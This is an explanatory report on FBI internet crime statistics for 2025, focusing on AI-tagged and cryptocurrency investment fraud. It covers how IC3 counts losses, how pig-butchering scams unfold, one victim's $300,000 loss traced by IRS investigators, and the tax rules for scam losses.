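# AI-linked investment and cryptocurrency fraud in the FBI's 2025 internet crime data

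## How the FBI counts internet crime, and how a crypto investment scam works

In April 2026 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) published its 2025 internet crime figures, which for the first time included a count of complaints that mention artificial intelligence (AI). People reported losing $8.6 billion to investment fraud, and the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* ties $632 million of that to AI. The report also counts 181,565 complaints involving cryptocurrency, with losses of $11.4 billion. People disagree about how much of this money AI helped to take, partly because of how the FBI arrives at such numbers.

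### From complaint to statistic

The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) is the FBI office that has collected reports of internet crime from the public since May 2000. Complaints have grown from a few thousand a month in its early days to almost 3,000 a day. Filing is voluntary and open to anyone, in any country, who believes an online crime has affected them, or to someone filing on their behalf. According to the FBI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, IC3 analysts review and research complaints, then forward them to law enforcement and partner agencies, which decide whether to open a case. IC3 does not investigate complaints itself. An FBI leaflet adds that IC3 groups related complaints into larger referrals, which give investigators more information than a single complaint would.

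The annual figures therefore count only what people chose to report. Most victims of consumer fraud report nothing, according to *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony to Congress from its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. The testimony cites a Justice Department estimate that 15% of fraud victims go to law enforcement. That estimate dates from 2015 and covers all kinds of fraud, so it can't reliably be used to scale up the crypto losses reported in 2025, but the reported figures almost certainly understate the true losses.

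The FBI's complaint form has seven steps. The complainant gives their contact details, details of the payments, whatever they know about the scammer, and a description of the incident in at most 3,500 characters, or about a page. Anyone who lost money must also enter the total lost. For a crypto payment, there are fields for the type of coin, the transaction's identifier, and the sending and receiving addresses. The Justice Department's leaflet *Report Fraud to the FBI* (2026) ranks payment details and the scammer's contact details as the most useful information and discourages a long account of the scam "narrative". None of the steps is about AI, so a complainant who suspects it was used will most likely mention it in the description, if at all.

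It is unclear whether analysts review every complaint. In its annual report the FBI says that they review complaints "as appropriate", but in its answers to the public it promises that someone will review every one. The analysts add what the FBI calls descriptive data, most importantly the crime type, such as investment fraud, extortion or identity theft. Each complaint gets only one crime type, yet the 26 types in the 2025 report add up to about 768,000 complaints, against a total of just over a million. The notes on the data don't explain the gap. The missing 240,000 complaints account for less than 3% of the losses, so a reasonable guess is that many of them involved little or no money and never received a crime type.

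Analysts also record an adjusted loss, which is the loss IC3 enters for a complaint after reviewing the complainant's own figure. Duplicates are a problem because complaints can't be edited after they are submitted. A victim who learns something new has to file again, and one with more than ten payments may need a second form to list them all. The FBI says it removes duplicate losses "as much as possible", converts foreign currencies when it can, and may revise a figure as an investigation proceeds. It does not describe in its notes any routine check of the claimed sum against bank or blockchain records.

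IC3 can add descriptors to the crime type, which are labels for the tool or medium involved. The three in the 2025 report are "Cryptocurrency", "AI Related" and "Crimes Against Children". IC3 uses them only for tracking, and a complaint only has to mention cryptocurrency or AI to get the matching label.

An invented case shows how the labels overlap. A retired teacher sees an online video in which a famous businessman recommends a trading site. Over two months she sends the site $50,000 in bitcoin, then finds she cannot withdraw it. In her complaint she writes that she now thinks the video was an AI fake. An analyst files the complaint under investment fraud and adds the cryptocurrency and AI descriptors. Her $50,000 is then included in the investment, cryptocurrency and AI totals, but counted only once in the grand total for the year. Adding the $8.6 billion to the $11.4 billion would therefore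 count much of the same money twice. If she had left out her remark about the video, the same fraud would have been included in the other totals but not in the AI total.

Many of these frauds begin as a romance and end as an investment. IC3 has separate categories for the two but allows only one crime type per complaint, so an analyst has to pick one.

The AI that complainants mention can take several forms. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that writes and answers text, such as the one behind ChatGPT. A deepfake is AI-made video, image or audio that imitates a real person, though *Deepfake Media Scams* (2025), a leaflet from the American Bankers Association Foundation and the FBI, applies the word to any media that AI generates or manipulates. Voice cloning uses AI to copy a particular person's voice. Criminals can use it to make a short clip of a "relative" in a crisis who needs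 money at once, according to the FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024).

### Why a crypto payment is hard to take back

Cryptocurrency is digital money. Its owner keeps it in a wallet and spends it with a private key, which works much like a password. Each wallet has an address, usually a long string of letters and numbers. Most newcomers get their first coins from an exchange, a business that sells cryptocurrency for ordinary money and buys it back.

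Someone who pays by credit card can dispute the charge, and a bank can try to recall a fraudulent wire transfer if it is told quickly. A cryptocurrency payment goes directly to the recipient, with no institution in between. Whoever holds the private key can send the coins anywhere in the world almost instantly. The FBI's *Cryptocurrency* page describes these transfers as irrevocable. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *What To Know About Cryptocurrency*, the payer usually gets the money back only if the recipient returns it.

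Cryptocurrency transfers are recorded on a public ledger, the blockchain, so investigators can follow them in ways that other kinds of money do not allow. They can start from the addresses and transaction identifiers on the complaint form. But the ledger does not show who owns each address. A thief who wants dollars must take the coins to an off-ramp, usually an exchange, where cryptocurrency is converted into ordinary money. If that exchange is in a country with lax rules on money laundering, the FBI says, US investigators may struggle to get any further.

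### The stages of the scam

In crypto investment fraud, a scammer gains the victim's trust over a long period and persuades them to pay cryptocurrency into a fake investment. It is also called "pig butchering", after the fattening of a pig before slaughter. *Victim as a Service* (2025), a study of scammers who hold long conversations with their targets, traces the practice to China in early 2016 and notes its later spread worldwide. In 2024 Interpol urged people to stop using the term because it harms victims (cited in Congressional Research Service, 2025). "Romance-baiting" is a common substitute, although many cases involve no romance.

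The first contact looks accidental or flattering. The FBI's *Investment Fraud* page lists fake wrong-number texts, matches on dating sites, job offers and messages on social media. The stranger soon proposes moving to a private messaging app. According to *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), which draws on interviews with trafficking survivors forced to do this work, scammers present the move as a matter of privacy and use it to get the conversation away from the social media platform's safeguards.

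Then, for weeks or months, money rarely comes up. The scammer builds a persona to match the victim, such as by claiming to be going through a divorce if the victim is. The scammer sends selfies and plenty of praise. In-person meetings fall through at the last minute, and the scammer may agree to an occasional video call but always prefers text. This takes much longer than most online scams, and the scammer expects far more money from each victim. *Victim as a Service* describes fake lottery and technical support scams as relying on volume, lasting days at most, and usually bringing in less than $2,000 per victim.

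Eventually investing comes up, often as something the new friend or the friend's uncle is supposedly good at. Many scammers avoid asking for money, which would be a warning sign, and instead talk about their own gains until the victim asks to join in.

To make the first payment, the victim opens an account at a reputable exchange, moves money there from a bank and buys cryptocurrency, all of which is legal. On the scammer's instructions, the victim then sends the coins to an "investment platform", a website or app that the scammers control. The scammers now have the money, and the balance on the victim's screen is a number they made up. An FBI official in TribLive's *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes* called it "a dummy account".

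The balance shown to the victim rises quickly. At this stage the scammers commonly let the victim withdraw some money, which the FBI says can include the original deposit as well as the "earnings". This is probably the most persuasive part of the scheme, because it reassures even a cautious person who tests the platform with a small sum. But a successful early withdrawal is no evidence that the investment exists, since a fraudulent platform can pay out a small sum just as an honest one would.

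The scammers then seek larger payments. They may claim to add their own funds so that the victim reaches a target, say that an opportunity closes in a few days, or offer a loan. By this stage a more experienced person may have taken over the conversation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports that workers at the bottom of the operation win the victim's trust and then hand over to managers, who extract the money. If a bank refuses a suspicious transfer, the scammers may collect cash instead. The FBI's *Scammers Use Couriers to Collect Cash in Cryptocurrency Investment Scams* (2026) describes couriers who pick up the cash at the victim's home and prove who sent them with a password or the serial number of a dollar bill. The victim's on-screen balance then rises by the amount handed over. Even when a victim loses a large sum in cash, IC3 can count the loss under cryptocurrency, because the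 descriptor requires only a reference to virtual currency.

The fraud usually becomes apparent when the victim tries to withdraw money in earnest. The scammers freeze the account and demand a tax or fee to release it, then demand more from anyone who pays. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024) analyzed 2,570 written accounts from victims. Of these, 275 described charges of this kind, with new fees at each attempt, and 190 described fake customer support staff who offered to fix the problem. The true shares may well be higher, because the counts include only what victims chose to write down. The FBI warns that victims often pay more to unlock their funds than they had deposited. By then, the scammers have probably long since moved the coins to wallets the victim cannot access.

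A recovery scam, in which someone offers to get the lost money back, often follows the first fraud. In the simplest version, described in the FBI's *Increase in Companies Falsely Claiming an Ability to Recover Funds Lost*, a firm that claims to trace cryptocurrency charges an upfront fee and then stops responding. In August 2025 the FBI also warned of fictitious law firms whose operators know the exact dates and amounts of a victim's earlier transfers. These details make the firms look official, but the operators may have got them from the original scammers. The loss that IC3 records for a recovery scam may include money lost in the first fraud, which complicates the count.

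Some impostors now pose as IC3 itself. In July 2026 the FBI described deepfake videos in which one of its senior leaders appears to urge victims to file a complaint on a website that copies IC3's. The real IC3 has no social media accounts, never contacts victims directly and never charges for recovering funds. The fake complaint form is a single page instead of the real form's seven steps, and it asks for a name, a phone number, an email address, the type of scam and the amount lost.

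## What the 2025 report says about investment fraud, cryptocurrency and AI

IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. The FBI published these totals on April 6, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The table below shows changes from the figures in the FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report*. AI-tagged complaints are those with the "AI Related" descriptor.

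| | Complaints | Change from 2024 | Losses | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | +17% | $20.877 billion | +26% |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | +52% | $8,648,617,756 | +32% |
| Cryptocurrency | 181,565 | +21% | $11,366,669,732 | +22% |
| AI-tagged, all crime types | 22,364 | no 2024 count | $893,346,472 | no 2024 count |
| AI-tagged investment fraud | 4,356 | no 2024 count | $632,041,188 | no 2024 count |
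| People aged 60 and over, all crime | 201,266 | +37% | $7.748 billion | +59% |

Investment fraud accounts for 7% of complaints and 41% of losses. Phishing and spoofing, the most common crime type, has more than twice as many complaints but only about 1% of losses. IC3 defines investment fraud broadly, as deception that leads people to buy something based on false information, so the category also includes Ponzi schemes and frauds on retirement savings. Investment fraud complaints grew faster than losses, so the average loss per complaint was lower than in 2024.

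Some of the coverage contains small errors. *New FBI Report*, from AARP, the US advocacy group for older people, attributes all $20.9 billion to Americans, but complainants in other countries account for almost $1.6 billion of it. Infosecurity Magazine compares $17.7 billion of "cyber-enabled fraud" in 2025 with $16 billion the year before. The FBI put the 2024 figure for that category at $13.7 billion, so the increase was about 29%, not 11%.

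The FBI also gives an average loss of $20,699 per complaint, but this is a poor measure of a typical victim's loss because many complaints involve no loss. In 2024, only 256,256 of 859,532 complaints reported a loss. The 2025 report doesn't give an equivalent count.

AARP reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which collects complaints about consumer fraud more generally, recorded $7.9 billion in investment scam losses for 2025. This is close to the FBI's total of $8.6 billion, but it only weakly confirms that total because the two agencies' data overlap.

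### Why the investment and crypto totals cannot be added

One complaint can count toward both totals, as the retired teacher's did, so adding them counts some losses twice. The sum would be $20.02 billion ($8.65 billion + $11.37 billion), or 96% of all losses reported to IC3 in 2025. That would leave less than $1 billion for all other crime, but business email compromise alone cost $3 billion.

The FBI also breaks down the cryptocurrency complaints by crime type, which makes it possible to remove the double counting. It lists 61,559 investment complaints involving cryptocurrency, with losses of $7.28 billion. That money is in both totals, so the correct sum is:

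$8.65 billion + $11.37 billion − $7.28 billion = $12.74 billion

Investment fraud and crimes involving cryptocurrency together account for $12.74 billion, or about 61% of reported losses. This total consists of $7.28 billion from investment fraud involving cryptocurrency, $4.09 billion from other crimes involving cryptocurrency, and $1.37 billion from investment fraud with no mention of cryptocurrency.

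Cryptocurrency is involved in 84% of investment fraud losses. Investment fraud accounts for 64% of cryptocurrency losses but only a third of cryptocurrency complaints. Extortion is the most common of the other cryptocurrency crimes, with 23,797 complaints but only $63 million in losses.

The $1.37 billion lost to investment fraud without cryptocurrency is the smallest part, but it grew fastest. The same subtraction for 2024 gives about $750 million, so these losses rose by more than 80%, compared with 25% for investment fraud involving cryptocurrency. Stock fraud may be part of the reason. The FBI's *Fraudsters Target US Stock Investors through Investment Clubs Accessed on Social Media* (2025) describes "ramp-and-dump" schemes, in which criminals secretly buy a large holding in a low-priced stock, then urge members of an online "investment club" to buy it over several weeks or months. Once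 the price has risen, the criminals sell, leaving the members with the losses. The stock is real, and victims can hold it in an ordinary brokerage account.

Complaints mentioning ramp-and-dump had at least quadrupled by July 2025, according to the same notice. But the FBI counts only about 1,600 complaints about investment clubs for the full year, with $160 million in losses. Even if all of those losses were new and none involved cryptocurrency, they would explain only about a quarter of the increase.

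### What makes up the crypto losses

The FBI highlights three kinds of cryptocurrency fraud in its report: investment fraud, recovery scams and payments through kiosks.

Crypto investment fraud is by far the largest, at about $7.2 billion (the FBI's tables differ slightly on the exact sum). Its 61,559 complaints exactly match the number of investment complaints with the cryptocurrency descriptor. The FBI therefore seems to count every complaint with both labels, whether or not the scammer spent months winning the victim's trust.

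Recovery scams come next, with 10,516 complaints and $1.4 billion in losses. That total can include money lost in the earlier fraud. If the retired teacher who lost $50,000 pays $4,000 to a fictitious law firm that promises to get it back, then reports the firm and enters $54,000 as her total loss, the recovery figure may rise by $54,000 rather than $4,000. Nobody outside IC3 can tell how often its analysts catch such duplicates. The average loss is about $133,000 per complaint, which is very high for an upfront fee, so most of the $1.4 billion is probably money that victims had already lost.

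The FBI reports more complaints about recovery scammers who pose as government officials. In one version, described in its July 2026 notice, the victim tells the original scammers of a plan to report the fraud to the FBI. Someone posing as an FBI agent then contacts the victim on Facebook Messenger and sends a link for "updating" the complaint.

The third heading covers kiosks, also called crypto ATMs, which take cash and send cryptocurrency to an address the customer supplies. The FBI counts 13,460 complaints and $389 million in losses, up 58% from 2024. People aged 60 and over lost $257 million of this, about two thirds. Kiosks are used more in other frauds than in fake investments. In 2024, the FBI linked $107 million of kiosk losses to fake technical support and $38 million to investment fraud.

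These three figures should not be added either. A kiosk is a way to pay, so a victim who feeds cash into one for a fake investment can be counted under both headings. The breakdown by crime type avoids the problem. After investment fraud, the largest cryptocurrency losses in the FBI figures come from:

- fake technical or customer support, $1.23 billion
- personal data breaches, meaning the theft or misuse of someone's private data, $939 million
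- romance and other confidence fraud, $395 million
- employment fraud, $288 million
- impersonation of government officials, $281 million

A minority of victims account for much of the money lost. About one in ten cryptocurrency complainants, 18,589 people, lost more than $100,000 each, so their combined losses must exceed $1.85 billion and are probably several times that.

### The AI-tagged complaints

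AI-tagged complaints make up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. Investment fraud accounts for about 71% of AI-tagged losses but only 19% of AI-tagged complaints. Its share of losses may be higher than 71%, because the FBI gives no crime type for about $95 million of the $893 million in AI-tagged losses.

Within investment fraud, AI-tagged cases make up 6.0% of complaints and 7.3% of losses. The next table compares this with other crime types.

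| Crime type | AI-tagged complaints | AI-tagged losses | AI-tagged share of the type's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech/customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence/romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $18.8 million | 1.4% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
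| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |

Investment fraud is large in the AI figures partly because it is large in the overall figures. AI-tagged complaints also account for a larger share of losses in investment fraud than in the rest of the data, where they make up only about 2%. Only copyright and counterfeiting has a higher share, and it had just 63 AI-tagged complaints.

In business email compromise, a criminal breaks into or imitates a company's email to redirect a payment. The FBI says chat generators can quickly write official-sounding messages in the style of a chief executive, and voice cloning can support a request for a wire transfer, though not every such scheme uses AI. It also describes romance scams that use AI-written profiles and scripts. Voice-cloning "distress" scams, among the best-known uses of AI in fraud, cost victims just over $5 million. AI-tagged investment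 losses are more than 100 times as large.

The employment figure may be a poor measure of harm. The FBI describes applicants who use voice spoofing, or possibly deepfaked voices, in online job interviews, where their lip movements do not quite match the sound. They generally seem to want access to the employer's computer network, which does not necessarily result in a financial loss.

Most AI-tagged losses also involved cryptocurrency. The FBI puts the overlap at $659 million (74% of AI-tagged losses) in one table and $742 million (83%) in another. By either figure, AI-tagged complaints account for only about 6% of cryptocurrency losses.

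These figures don't show whether AI-related fraud is growing, because IC3 had no AI descriptor in earlier years. The full headline of DeltaPlex News' *FBI Reports Record $21 Billion Lost to Cybercrime in 2025* also includes the words "AI Fraud Rises". That may well be true, but the 2025 figures can only serve as a baseline for later comparisons.

### Losses by age

Reported investment losses rose steeply with age. People aged 60 and over reported the largest losses of any age group, $3.52 billion across 16,926 complaints. People in their twenties reported losing $163 million across 6,102 complaints. The older group filed less than three times as many complaints but lost more than 21 times as much money. A likely reason is that most people in their twenties have much less savings to lose.

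The older group's $3.5 billion in investment losses is 41% of the total, or 49% if complaints that give no age are excluded. The FBI puts the group's total cryptocurrency losses at $4.3 billion or $4.4 billion, depending on the table.

The same group reported $352 million in AI-tagged losses, or 39% of the AI total. AI-tagged cases make up 4.5% of their losses, compared with 4.3% for all complainants, so the 39% share does not mean that AI plays an especially large part in fraud against older people. Older people mention AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else, but the losses in those complaints are large, averaging about $112,000.

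Between 2024 and 2025, complaints from people over 60 rose 37%, from 147,127 to 201,266, and their losses rose 59%, from $4.885 billion to $7.748 billion. DeltaPlex News mistakenly gave 37% as the increase in losses. AARP correctly reported an increase of "about 60 percent".

Even the correct figure probably overstates how much older people's losses grew, because the share of complaints that included an age rose from about 63% in 2024 to 78% in 2025. Some of the apparent increase must come from older victims who would previously have been missing from the age tables. If people who gave no age resemble those who did, the older group's losses rose by roughly 40%. That assumption may be wrong, since companies that file complaints may have no age to enter.

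The same caution applies to investment losses. The recorded losses of people aged 60 and over nearly doubled, from $1.83 billion to $3.52 billion, but the share of investment losses with a known age also rose, from 61% to 83%. The older group's share of losses with a known age rose less, from 46% to 49%.

The FBI's published average losses for this group are also misleading. The average loss per complaint rose from about $33,000 in 2024 to $38,500 in 2025, but the FBI published a 2024 average of $83,000. The 2025 figure is total losses divided by all complaints, and the $33,000 comes from the same calculation for 2024. The FBI probably left complaints with no loss out of its published 2024 figure.

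### How the FBI says scammers use AI in investment fraud

The FBI's 2025 report describes two main uses of AI in investment scams. Scammers use it to improve their conversations with potential victims, quickly generating thousands that each look different. Presumably, victims can then no longer spot a scam by searching for a suspicious message online and finding that other people received the same one.

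The other use is fake endorsement. The FBI says investment clubs promote fraudulent opportunities with AI-generated video and voices of celebrities, chief executives or other trusted figures. The fakes appear on social media or in video calls and often look professional, which makes the scam harder to spot.

The FBI's December 2024 notice on generative AI is more detailed, and its examples match several stages of crypto investment fraud. The FBI says criminals use AI to create large numbers of fake social media profiles with realistic photos, which they use to make first contact. Translation tools help foreign scammers avoid spelling and grammar mistakes that might put off an American target. AI can also produce more photos of the same invented person to send in private.

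Scammers using the older method were reluctant to appear on video calls, a weakness that AI-generated video can help them overcome. The FBI says criminals now make videos to "prove" that an online contact is real, and generate video for live chats in which they pose as executives or other authority figures. AI can also write the text for a fake investment's website and produce promotional videos. Some fraudulent sites have AI chatbots that prompt visitors to click on malicious links.

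The FBI gives these as examples of what criminals do, without indicating how often they do it. It lists them in the 2025 report under the heading "How AI Could Be Used in Frauds/Scams", and it doesn't divide the 4,356 AI-tagged investment complaints into those about messages, images, voices or video. Its account of investment clubs is also only partly supported. The report's AI section links to the July 2025 notice on ramp-and-dump schemes, in which the FBI mentions bots, fake accounts and the impersonation of well-known stock analysts, but no AI-generated video or voices. That detail may have come from complaints the FBI received later in the year.

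The FBI says AI-tagged investment losses are so small compared with the total of more than $8 billion because many victims do not realize how much AI may be involved.

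## The IRS investigators' warning and one victim's loss of $300,000

Kyle Holder, who lost almost $300,000 to a crypto scam, may be one of the victims the FBI has in mind. Investigators on her case from IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI), the law enforcement arm of the US Internal Revenue Service, think the scammers probably used AI, but the published account gives no sign that she noticed any. CBS News reported her story in April 2026 in *AI is fueling a massive surge in crypto fraud schemes*.

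### What happened to Kyle Holder

Holder, 73, was an occupational therapist until an injury made the work impossible. Around Christmas 2024 she received a message on WhatsApp, the app she used to keep in touch with family and friends, offering to coach her in cryptocurrency investing. She liked the idea of earning money from home, so she asked for more information.

Someone calling herself Niamh answered and began asking about Holder's life. Niamh said she was a single parent like Holder, who came to think of her as a friend. The messages mixed affection with business. In one exchange, Niamh called Holder "honey", asked how she had slept, and then asked whether her funds had reached her Citibank account.

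Niamh and a second scammer, supposedly from a "customer service team", coached Holder through opening two crypto wallets. Holder sent a small sum to an account linked to the scammers, and thousands of dollars then appeared in her wallet. CBS doesn't explain whether this was real cryptocurrency or a fake balance. Either would have reassured her, much as a small early withdrawal reassures other victims. Niamh promised that her team would pay the taxes on whatever they earned together.

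Then Niamh asked for help. She wrote that the money she had "lent" Holder included child support for her daughter, Alice, and that some of it came from loans. Holder kept sending money and eventually sent almost $300,000 to 14 wallets.

After about two months, Holder had received no money back, and she asked Niamh to assure her that this was not a scam. Niamh blamed Holder for sending money to the wrong wallet and told her to ask for help from customer service, which was run by the people who had taken her money. The messages became threatening, and Niamh wrote, "You have made a fatal mistake."

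Holder had wanted to leave something to her children, but her life savings were gone in less than three months. When she realized this, she no longer wanted to live, and for weeks she had trouble getting out of bed. Social services checked on her, and police eventually took her to a hospital. Social workers arranged for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, to pay for an assisted living facility on Long Island, where she shares a small room.

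The average loss per cryptocurrency complaint in 2025 was $62,604, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *Scam artists are posing as IRS agents to drain crypto wallets*. Holder's $300,000 loss was nearly five times that average.

### Where the money went

Agents at IRS-CI's New York field office traced the payments. The criminals had moved the cryptocurrency from the 14 wallets into five new ones to make it harder to follow, and then to an exchange. They combined it with other victims' money and cashed out more than $5 million in total through the exchange.

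Holder's savings were less than 6% of the $5 million. At the average loss for a cryptocurrency complaint, that sum would represent about 80 victims, but the true number could be very different, and the agents were still trying to identify the others. By tracing the money, they had found a much larger fraud than Holder could have described in a complaint.

It had not led the investigators to a suspect. "They could be anywhere in the world," said Harry Chavis, the special agent in charge. CBS doesn't name the exchange or report what its records showed about the account holder.

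### What Chavis said about AI

Chavis said criminals can use the dark web, a part of the internet that requires special software to reach, to buy personal data from hacks and leaks, and lists of people who have fallen for earlier scams. According to Chavis, they then use "dark AI tools to write scripts to literally go specifically to the victim".

This is plausible, but it describes what criminals can do in general, and AI's role in this case is an inference. CBS opens its report by stating as fact that the scammers used AI to manipulate Holder, but later reports Chavis as saying only that they "likely" used such tools. CBS mentions no recovered script or seized software, and with no suspects, the agents presumably had no scammer's computer to search.

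The published messages don't show whether the scammers used AI. Niamh's claim to be a single parent would fit a script based on stolen data, but Niamh was always asking Holder about herself and could have adapted the story to her answers. The line "how could you make such a little mistake? This is very bad" reads more like a person writing in a second language than an LLM's polished output. That isn't strong evidence either, since scammers can use AI for some messages and write others themselves.

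The headline's "massive surge" has even less support. CBS cites the overall losses the FBI reported for 2025 but gives no figure for how much AI contributed to them or how that has changed.

A complaint like Holder's also probably wouldn't have been tagged as AI-related. The label requires a complaint to mention AI, and a scam conducted by text message gave her little reason to do so. CBS doesn't mention whether she filed a complaint with IC3. If she had filed one after hearing Chavis's theory and repeated it there, her $300,000 loss could have been included in the AI total without any better evidence that the scammers had used AI.

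### Why a tax agency investigates crypto fraud

IRS-CI investigates tax crimes, money laundering, identity theft, public corruption and other financial crimes. Moving stolen cryptocurrency through a series of wallets to hide its origin can be money laundering, so IRS-CI can investigate a case like Holder's even if nobody has filed a false tax return.

The agency also has experience tracing money. In the IRS's *Arizona man pleads guilty to money laundering charges*, about a $13 million cryptocurrency Ponzi scheme, the head of IRS-CI's Los Angeles office praised its "unique ability to unravel complex financial transactions". In August 2026 a federal jury convicted Brent Kovar, a Las Vegas business owner, of fraudulently obtaining $24 million (IRS, *Jury convicts Las Vegas business owner of cryptocurrency Ponzi scheme*, 2026). Both cases had an identifiable defendant in the United States, which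 probably makes them much easier to prosecute than Holder's.

On June 15, 2026, the IRS (2026) reported that IRS-CI had opened 255 elder fraud investigations since fiscal year 2021, involving $885.86 million in alleged fraud. IRS-CI opened 97 of them in fiscal 2025 and 64 in the first half of fiscal 2026, a pace of about 128 a year. Cases from the last two years account for $736.82 million, or 83%, of the alleged fraud.

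These figures may reflect a change in the agency's priorities as well as a rise in fraud. They cover romance scams, fake lotteries, government impersonation and other schemes, and the IRS doesn't give separate figures for cryptocurrency or AI. People aged 60 and over filed about 2,000 complaints with IC3 in 2025 for every elder fraud investigation IRS-CI opened that fiscal year. One investigation can cover many victims, and other agencies take cases too, but most complainants can't expect an IRS-CI investigation of their own. The agency reports convictions in nearly 97% of the cases it prosecuted, but that rate excludes cases without a suspect.

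IRS-CI issued two other warnings relevant to crypto fraud in 2026. In April its Atlanta office urged taxpayers to watch for Ponzi schemes, pyramid schemes and crypto investment fraud, according to Valdosta Today's *IRS Warns of Crypto and Investment Scams*. The office advised people to be wary of anyone who avoids video calls. This is still sensible, but a video call is now poor proof of identity because scammers can generate live video.

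The second warning, the IRS's *Fraud alert* (2026) of July 30, concerned fake IRS letters mailed to cryptocurrency holders. The letters set a deadline for joining a nonexistent "Digital Asset Compliance Portal". A QR code leads to a copy of the IRS website that may ask for wallet details or the login for an exchange account. With these, the thieves can take the coins directly instead of spending months persuading the owner to send them. Coinbase, a large exchange, and its partner firm DarkTower traced the site to a domain registered through a Hong Kong company just days before the letters went out.

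AI does not appear in the June figures or the April and July warnings, so the case for its importance in IRS-CI's 2026 statements comes mainly from the CBS interview. The omission doesn't contradict Chavis, since advice to the public naturally focuses on things people can check, such as an unexpected letter or a demand for secrecy.

### How a victim can owe tax on stolen money

Holder's losses included retirement savings. Savers generally don't owe income tax on money in a traditional individual retirement account (IRA) or a 401(k), an employer's retirement plan, until they withdraw it. If a victim empties such an account to pay a scammer, the withdrawal is taxable even though the money is gone. Anyone under 59½ usually owes an additional 10%. Holder was too old for that charge, and CBS doesn't report what kind of retirement account she had or whether she received a tax bill.

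Victims' tax bills can be ruinous. AARP's *Change May Be Coming for Scam Victims* describes Lori Flowers, who "loaned" $675,000 from retirement savings, other savings and loans to a man she had met online. She then learned that she owed $225,000 in federal tax and filed for bankruptcy. In another case, Suzanne and Dennis Gomas owed more than $412,000 after their daughter stole nearly $2 million from them. The judge upheld the IRS's refusal to allow a deduction but wrote that the outcome "seems unjust".

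The Star's *AI stole their life savings* connects this problem with AI. In it, the lawyer Courtney Werning describes victims who withdraw retirement money after sophisticated AI-driven scams. But the only client the article describes in any detail met a scammer online, who built trust over time and sent a realistic check for $100,000. None of that requires AI, and the tax rules are the same whether or not a scammer uses it.

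A theft loss deduction can cancel some or all of the tax. Before 2018, victims could deduct losses from most thefts, subject to limits based on income. A 2017 tax law then restricted the deduction for personal theft losses to those caused by federally declared disasters. That restriction was due to expire after 2025, but in July 2025 Congress made it permanent and added state-declared disasters, according to Washington State Bar News' *Deceived and Deductible* (2025). Losses in a transaction "entered into for profit" remain deductible, so whether a victim can claim the deduction depends largely on why they sent the money.

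The most detailed guidance is a memorandum that the IRS Office of Chief Counsel released in March 2025, *Allowance of Theft Losses for Victims of Scams Under I.R.C. Section 165* (Goldstein, 2025). It applies the law to five hypothetical victims who lost money from retirement and other investment accounts.

| Scam | Why the victim moved the money | Deductible? |
|---|---|---|
| A fake bank fraud specialist says the victim's accounts are in danger | To protect and reinvest it | Yes |
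| A fake cryptocurrency platform pays out twice, then blocks withdrawals | To invest | Yes |
| A thief steals passwords and empties the accounts | The victim did not move it; the original purpose was investment | Yes |
| An online romantic partner asks for help with medical bills | To help | No |
| A caller uses an AI clone of a grandson's voice to fake a kidnapping | To pay a ransom | No |

Only one scam in the memorandum involves AI. Its victim gets no deduction because the payment was a ransom, made with no hope of profit, and not because the scam used AI. If a romance leads to a fake investment, Goldstein treats the loss like the one on the cryptocurrency platform.

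Holder's case looks most like the cryptocurrency example, because she was trying to invest. Her position may be weaker for any money she sent mainly to help Niamh, the supposed single mother who had lent her child support. The IRS would consider why she sent the money, and her messages would be important evidence.

The IRS has since included the memorandum's approach in its ordinary guidance. For 2025 returns, the IRS's *Publication 547* sets three conditions for deducting a scam loss:

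- the scam was theft under state law
- the victim has no reasonable prospect of getting the money back
- the loss arose from a transaction entered into for profit

The victim must be able to prove the theft and the amount, but doesn't need a conviction. Carlton Fields' *Pig butchering victims must prove theft under state criminal law* treats proving the theft as the difficult part. A victim who can't name the thief may still get the deduction. In August 2026 the US Tax Court allowed a $925,000 deduction in *Deutsch v. Commissioner* although the evidence never established who took the money, according to Greenback's *Investment Scam Losses Stay Deductible as Tax Court Allows $925,000 Claim*.

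Victims claim the loss in Section B of Form 4684, which covers business and investment property, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 4684*. They can generally deduct the money they put in, including retirement money on which they owe tax, but not the fake profits shown on their screens. They can use a simpler procedure for Ponzi schemes only if the authorities have charged the perpetrator or taken certain other legal steps. Holder wouldn't qualify because no perpetrator has been identified.

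Timing can reduce the deduction's value. Victims claim it for the year they discover the fraud, or later if they still have a reasonable prospect of recovering the money. In an example from the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *IRS Chief Counsel Advice on Theft Loss Deductions for Scam Victims* (2025), someone who normally earns $50,000 withdraws $100,000 from a 401(k) for a scammer, which raises that year's taxable income to $150,000. If the victim discovers the fraud two years later, they have only $50,000 of income to set against the $100,000 loss. Holder probably avoided this problem, because she seems to have sent most of the money and discovered the fraud in early 2025. But if she had hardly any other income, any deduction beyond her taxable retirement withdrawals would be worth little to her.

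Victims who can't deduct the loss can ask the IRS to accept less than the full tax. AARP describes this process as slow and rarely successful. When a couple in their eighties who had lost $1 million made such an offer, the IRS rejected it and told them to sell their home.

On September 15, 2026, the House of Representatives voted 408–17 to pass the Tax Relief for Fraud Victims Act (H.R. 9500), which would change these rules (Almazora, 2026, *House passes bipartisan bill offering fraud victims tax relief*). The bill would also let victims of romance and kidnapping scams deduct the part of their loss above 10% of their adjusted gross income (roughly, total income before most deductions). A romance scam victim with $150,000 in income and a $100,000 loss could deduct about $85,000, compared with nothing under current law. Victims could claim the loss in the year it occurred, and the 10% charge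 on early withdrawals would no longer apply to qualifying fraud losses.

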